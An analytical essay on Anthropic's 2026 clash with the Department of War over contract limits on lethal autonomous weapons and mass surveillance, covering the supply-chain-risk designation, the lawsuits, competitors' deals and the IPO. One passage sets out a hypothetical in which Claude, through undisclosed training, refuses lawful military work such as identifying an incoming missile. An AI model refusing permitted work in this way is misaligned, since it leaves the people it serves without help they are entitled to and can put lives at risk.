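The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two contractual bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts.

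In practice, the two sets of terms differ only for uses that are legal. US law doesn't forbid all weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. Agencies can also buy some records about Americans, such as location data from phone apps, that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. An AI model could search millions of people's records at once. The Pentagon's terms would let officials and Congress decide whether to allow such uses of Claude, while Anthropic's terms would prohibit them.

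Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on X that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from its two exceptions.

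Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. It also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the administration had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

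### The government's reasons

The government argued that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to reject lawful uses of its product. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the government also said it had come to distrust Anthropic and feared that the company had built undisclosed guardrails into Claude to enforce its own policies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

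This fear is plausible because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and a customer may not find out until the model refuses one. If Claude refused to help an officer identify an incoming missile because Anthropic had trained it to avoid anything resembling targeting, people could die.

But a contract allowing any lawful use wouldn't remove this risk, because a company could sign it and still train its model to refuse. The government could answer that Anthropic revealed something about its intentions by refusing to sign. That would be a reason for the Pentagon to stop using Claude, but it doesn't explain why a defence contractor shouldn't use Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products.

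Anthropic also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk. A large organisation can't quickly replace software it relies on, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider".

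### Court rulings and export controls

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws against it. On 8 April, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend one of the supply-chain-risk designations while it considered the case. The judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's finances. A judge in California had already blocked the broader ban on Anthropic's technology.

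On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the decision. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. Hegseth presented the controls as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever". But a different department had imposed them, and his reaction doesn't show that they were a punishment for what happened in February.

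On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, set aside the other designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim".

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). By two votes to one, the judges upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. Judge Lin's ruling concerned a different law, so it didn't block this exclusion.

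On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would leave American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

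### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so all four faced a similar choice. A few days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI reportedly agreed to allow any lawful use of Grok in classified systems.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. Sam Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, terms that sound much like Anthropic's two exceptions. But the contract language that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, and the ban on using them to direct autonomous weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Altman soon conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI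 added wording against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

Google reportedly agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose in classified work. Under the reported terms, Gemini is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations.

The government was therefore willing to accept language about surveillance and weapons as long as the supplier couldn't use it to block something legal. This supports the Pentagon's claim that it objected to a supplier having control. But OpenAI's amended wording on surveillance partly meets what Anthropic had asked for, and OpenAI got it days after the government blacklisted Anthropic. The administration may have been more flexible with a company it liked better.

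### How users, staff and investors reacted

Some users punished OpenAI by removing the ChatGPT app. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. But a large percentage increase may represent few removals if few people remove the app on a normal day, and ChatGPT remained much more popular than Claude. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so new users of its free app would have had little immediate effect on revenue.

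Employees objected too. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement, and hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI's amendment suggests that criticism had some influence on the details, but neither company gave up its contract.

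A surprising range of groups supported Anthropic, including retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The court also listed investors who choose companies partly for their values, though they are not typical shareholders. Four technology trade associations, whose members include Anthropic's competitors, also filed a brief. Any of those companies could be the next to disagree with the Pentagon, and opposing the government through an association is safer than opposing it alone.

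### What Anthropic told investors

Companies selling shares must describe the main risks to their business. In its 26 October prospectus, Anthropic wrote that its positions on AI safety and regulation could expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company listed possible investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. It also mentioned an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the risk that the export controls would return.

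Anthropic said the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thought any of this was, because companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk. Shareholders may sue over a risk that a company leaves out. Anthropic also said that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. That statement is more informative, because a company trying to reassure investors about its relations with the government would have had good reason to promise to stop.

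### What refusal cost shareholders

Anthropic directly lost little business. Government contracts provided less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Its full $200 million Pentagon contract would have equalled about four days of revenue in early 2026.

The larger risk was that other customers would leave. Anthropic gave the court evidence that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might stop even where the law doesn't require it, because it is inconvenient to use one AI supplier for military work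 and another for everything else.

Anthropic's results show no obvious damage. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. But few companies could keep growing by 144% a quarter, and Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing, along with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations.

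None of this shows that refusing was free. The cost to shareholders is:

cost of refusing = value without the dispute − value with the dispute

We can observe only the second value, a reported $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's revenue that quarter would have been $18.5 billion if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Refusing would then have cost it $1.5 billion, even though revenue grew sharply. If revenue would have been only $16.5 billion, because the publicity from refusing attracted customers, refusing would have brought in an extra $0.5 billion. The reported revenue is consistent with both cases.

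High demand for computing makes the dispute's cost even harder to measure. Anthropic was paying high prices for extra capacity at short notice, which suggests that demand exceeded its long-term supply. Other customers may have quickly taken up the capacity that the government and its contractors stopped using. In that case, the dispute would cost Anthropic little during the shortage and more once computing became plentiful.

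### What the share sale shows

On 10 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, according to its announcement of the sale (Anthropic, 2026). It sold them for $83, about 12% above the middle of that range. It also sold more shares than it had first proposed, and the offering raised $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to buy extra shares, the company reported when the sale closed (Anthropic, 2026). When trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November, the shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the sale price (Constantin, 2026).

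Investors were willing to buy shares in a company in open conflict with the government. But the increase from the first range of $70–78 to $83 doesn't measure what they thought of the refusal. Everyone involved had known about the dispute for more than eight months when Anthropic set that range, so it probably already included any discount for political risk. The higher price shows that demand was stronger than Anthropic and its banks had expected. Without the dispute, the shares might have sold for $90, or for only $80 if the refusal helped the company's reputation.

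An event study can't settle this either, because Anthropic had no public share price in February. Some of its shareholders, including Amazon and Alphabet, were publicly traded, but the effect on their share prices would have been too small to detect. Suppose a listed company worth $2 trillion owned a tenth of Anthropic when Anthropic was worth $400 billion. If the designation cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the listed company would lose $4 billion, or 0.2% of its own value. That is a tenth of the 2% daily movement in MacKinlay's more favourable case.

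The D.C. Circuit's decision on whether to rehear the case could be a better test, because Anthropic's shares now trade every day. But the price would move only to the extent that the decision surprised investors, and ordinary daily movements could easily hide the effect.

### Which view the case supports

Anthropic's refusal is a serious counterexample to the view that companies follow the party in power. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and the government had made a clear demand with a deadline. A company concerned mainly with its share price over the next year would also have had reason to avoid a fight that could frighten investors before a public offering.

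A more careful version of that view predicts that companies will give way in proportion to what the government can do to them. This fits the events better, because Anthropic earned very little from government contracts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. However, the government's power over Anthropic extended well beyond contracts, as the export controls showed in June.

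The neutral view explains part of Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic's two prohibitions predated Hegseth's demand and would have applied under a Democratic president too, so the government, not Anthropic, changed its position. But the neutral view also predicts that companies will avoid unprofitable public fights, and Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions it described as narrow.

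The view that the people in charge decide how a company responds fits this case better than either of these does. Four companies selling similar products received similar demands from the same officials but responded differently. Amodei had warned about the dangers of AI for years and refused terms that he thought would make them worse. The founders' 50.1% voting share can't explain his decision, because they received it only just before the November offering. He had to rely on the board and other investors to tolerate the risk.

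Pressure from staff is hard to separate from the founders' beliefs. Many people join Anthropic because of its position on safety, and some might have left if it had dropped the prohibitions. Businesses may also prefer a supplier that keeps to its published rules under pressure. If those benefits were large enough to make the refusal good for the company's long-run value, a patient shareholder might have made the same decision.

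### Where Anthropic accommodated the administration

Anthropic tried to stay on good terms with the government in other ways. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused it of promoting "woke AI" and of using fear to win regulation that would benefit it. Amodei responded with a long statement that 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes as grovelling. He said that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same things, noted that the company had publicly praised Trump's AI plan, and cited studies finding that Claude was not unusually biased. Anthropic published its test of political even-handedness a few weeks later.

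But Amodei's statement also defended the company's support for a California law on AI safety, which Sacks had attacked. Anthropic mostly offered the administration praise, cooperation on shared goals and evidence of work it was already doing. Its larger concession was to loosen its terms for national security customers, letting the military use Claude in ways other customers could not. Any goodwill this earned did not protect Anthropic four months later, when it refused to drop the last two restrictions.
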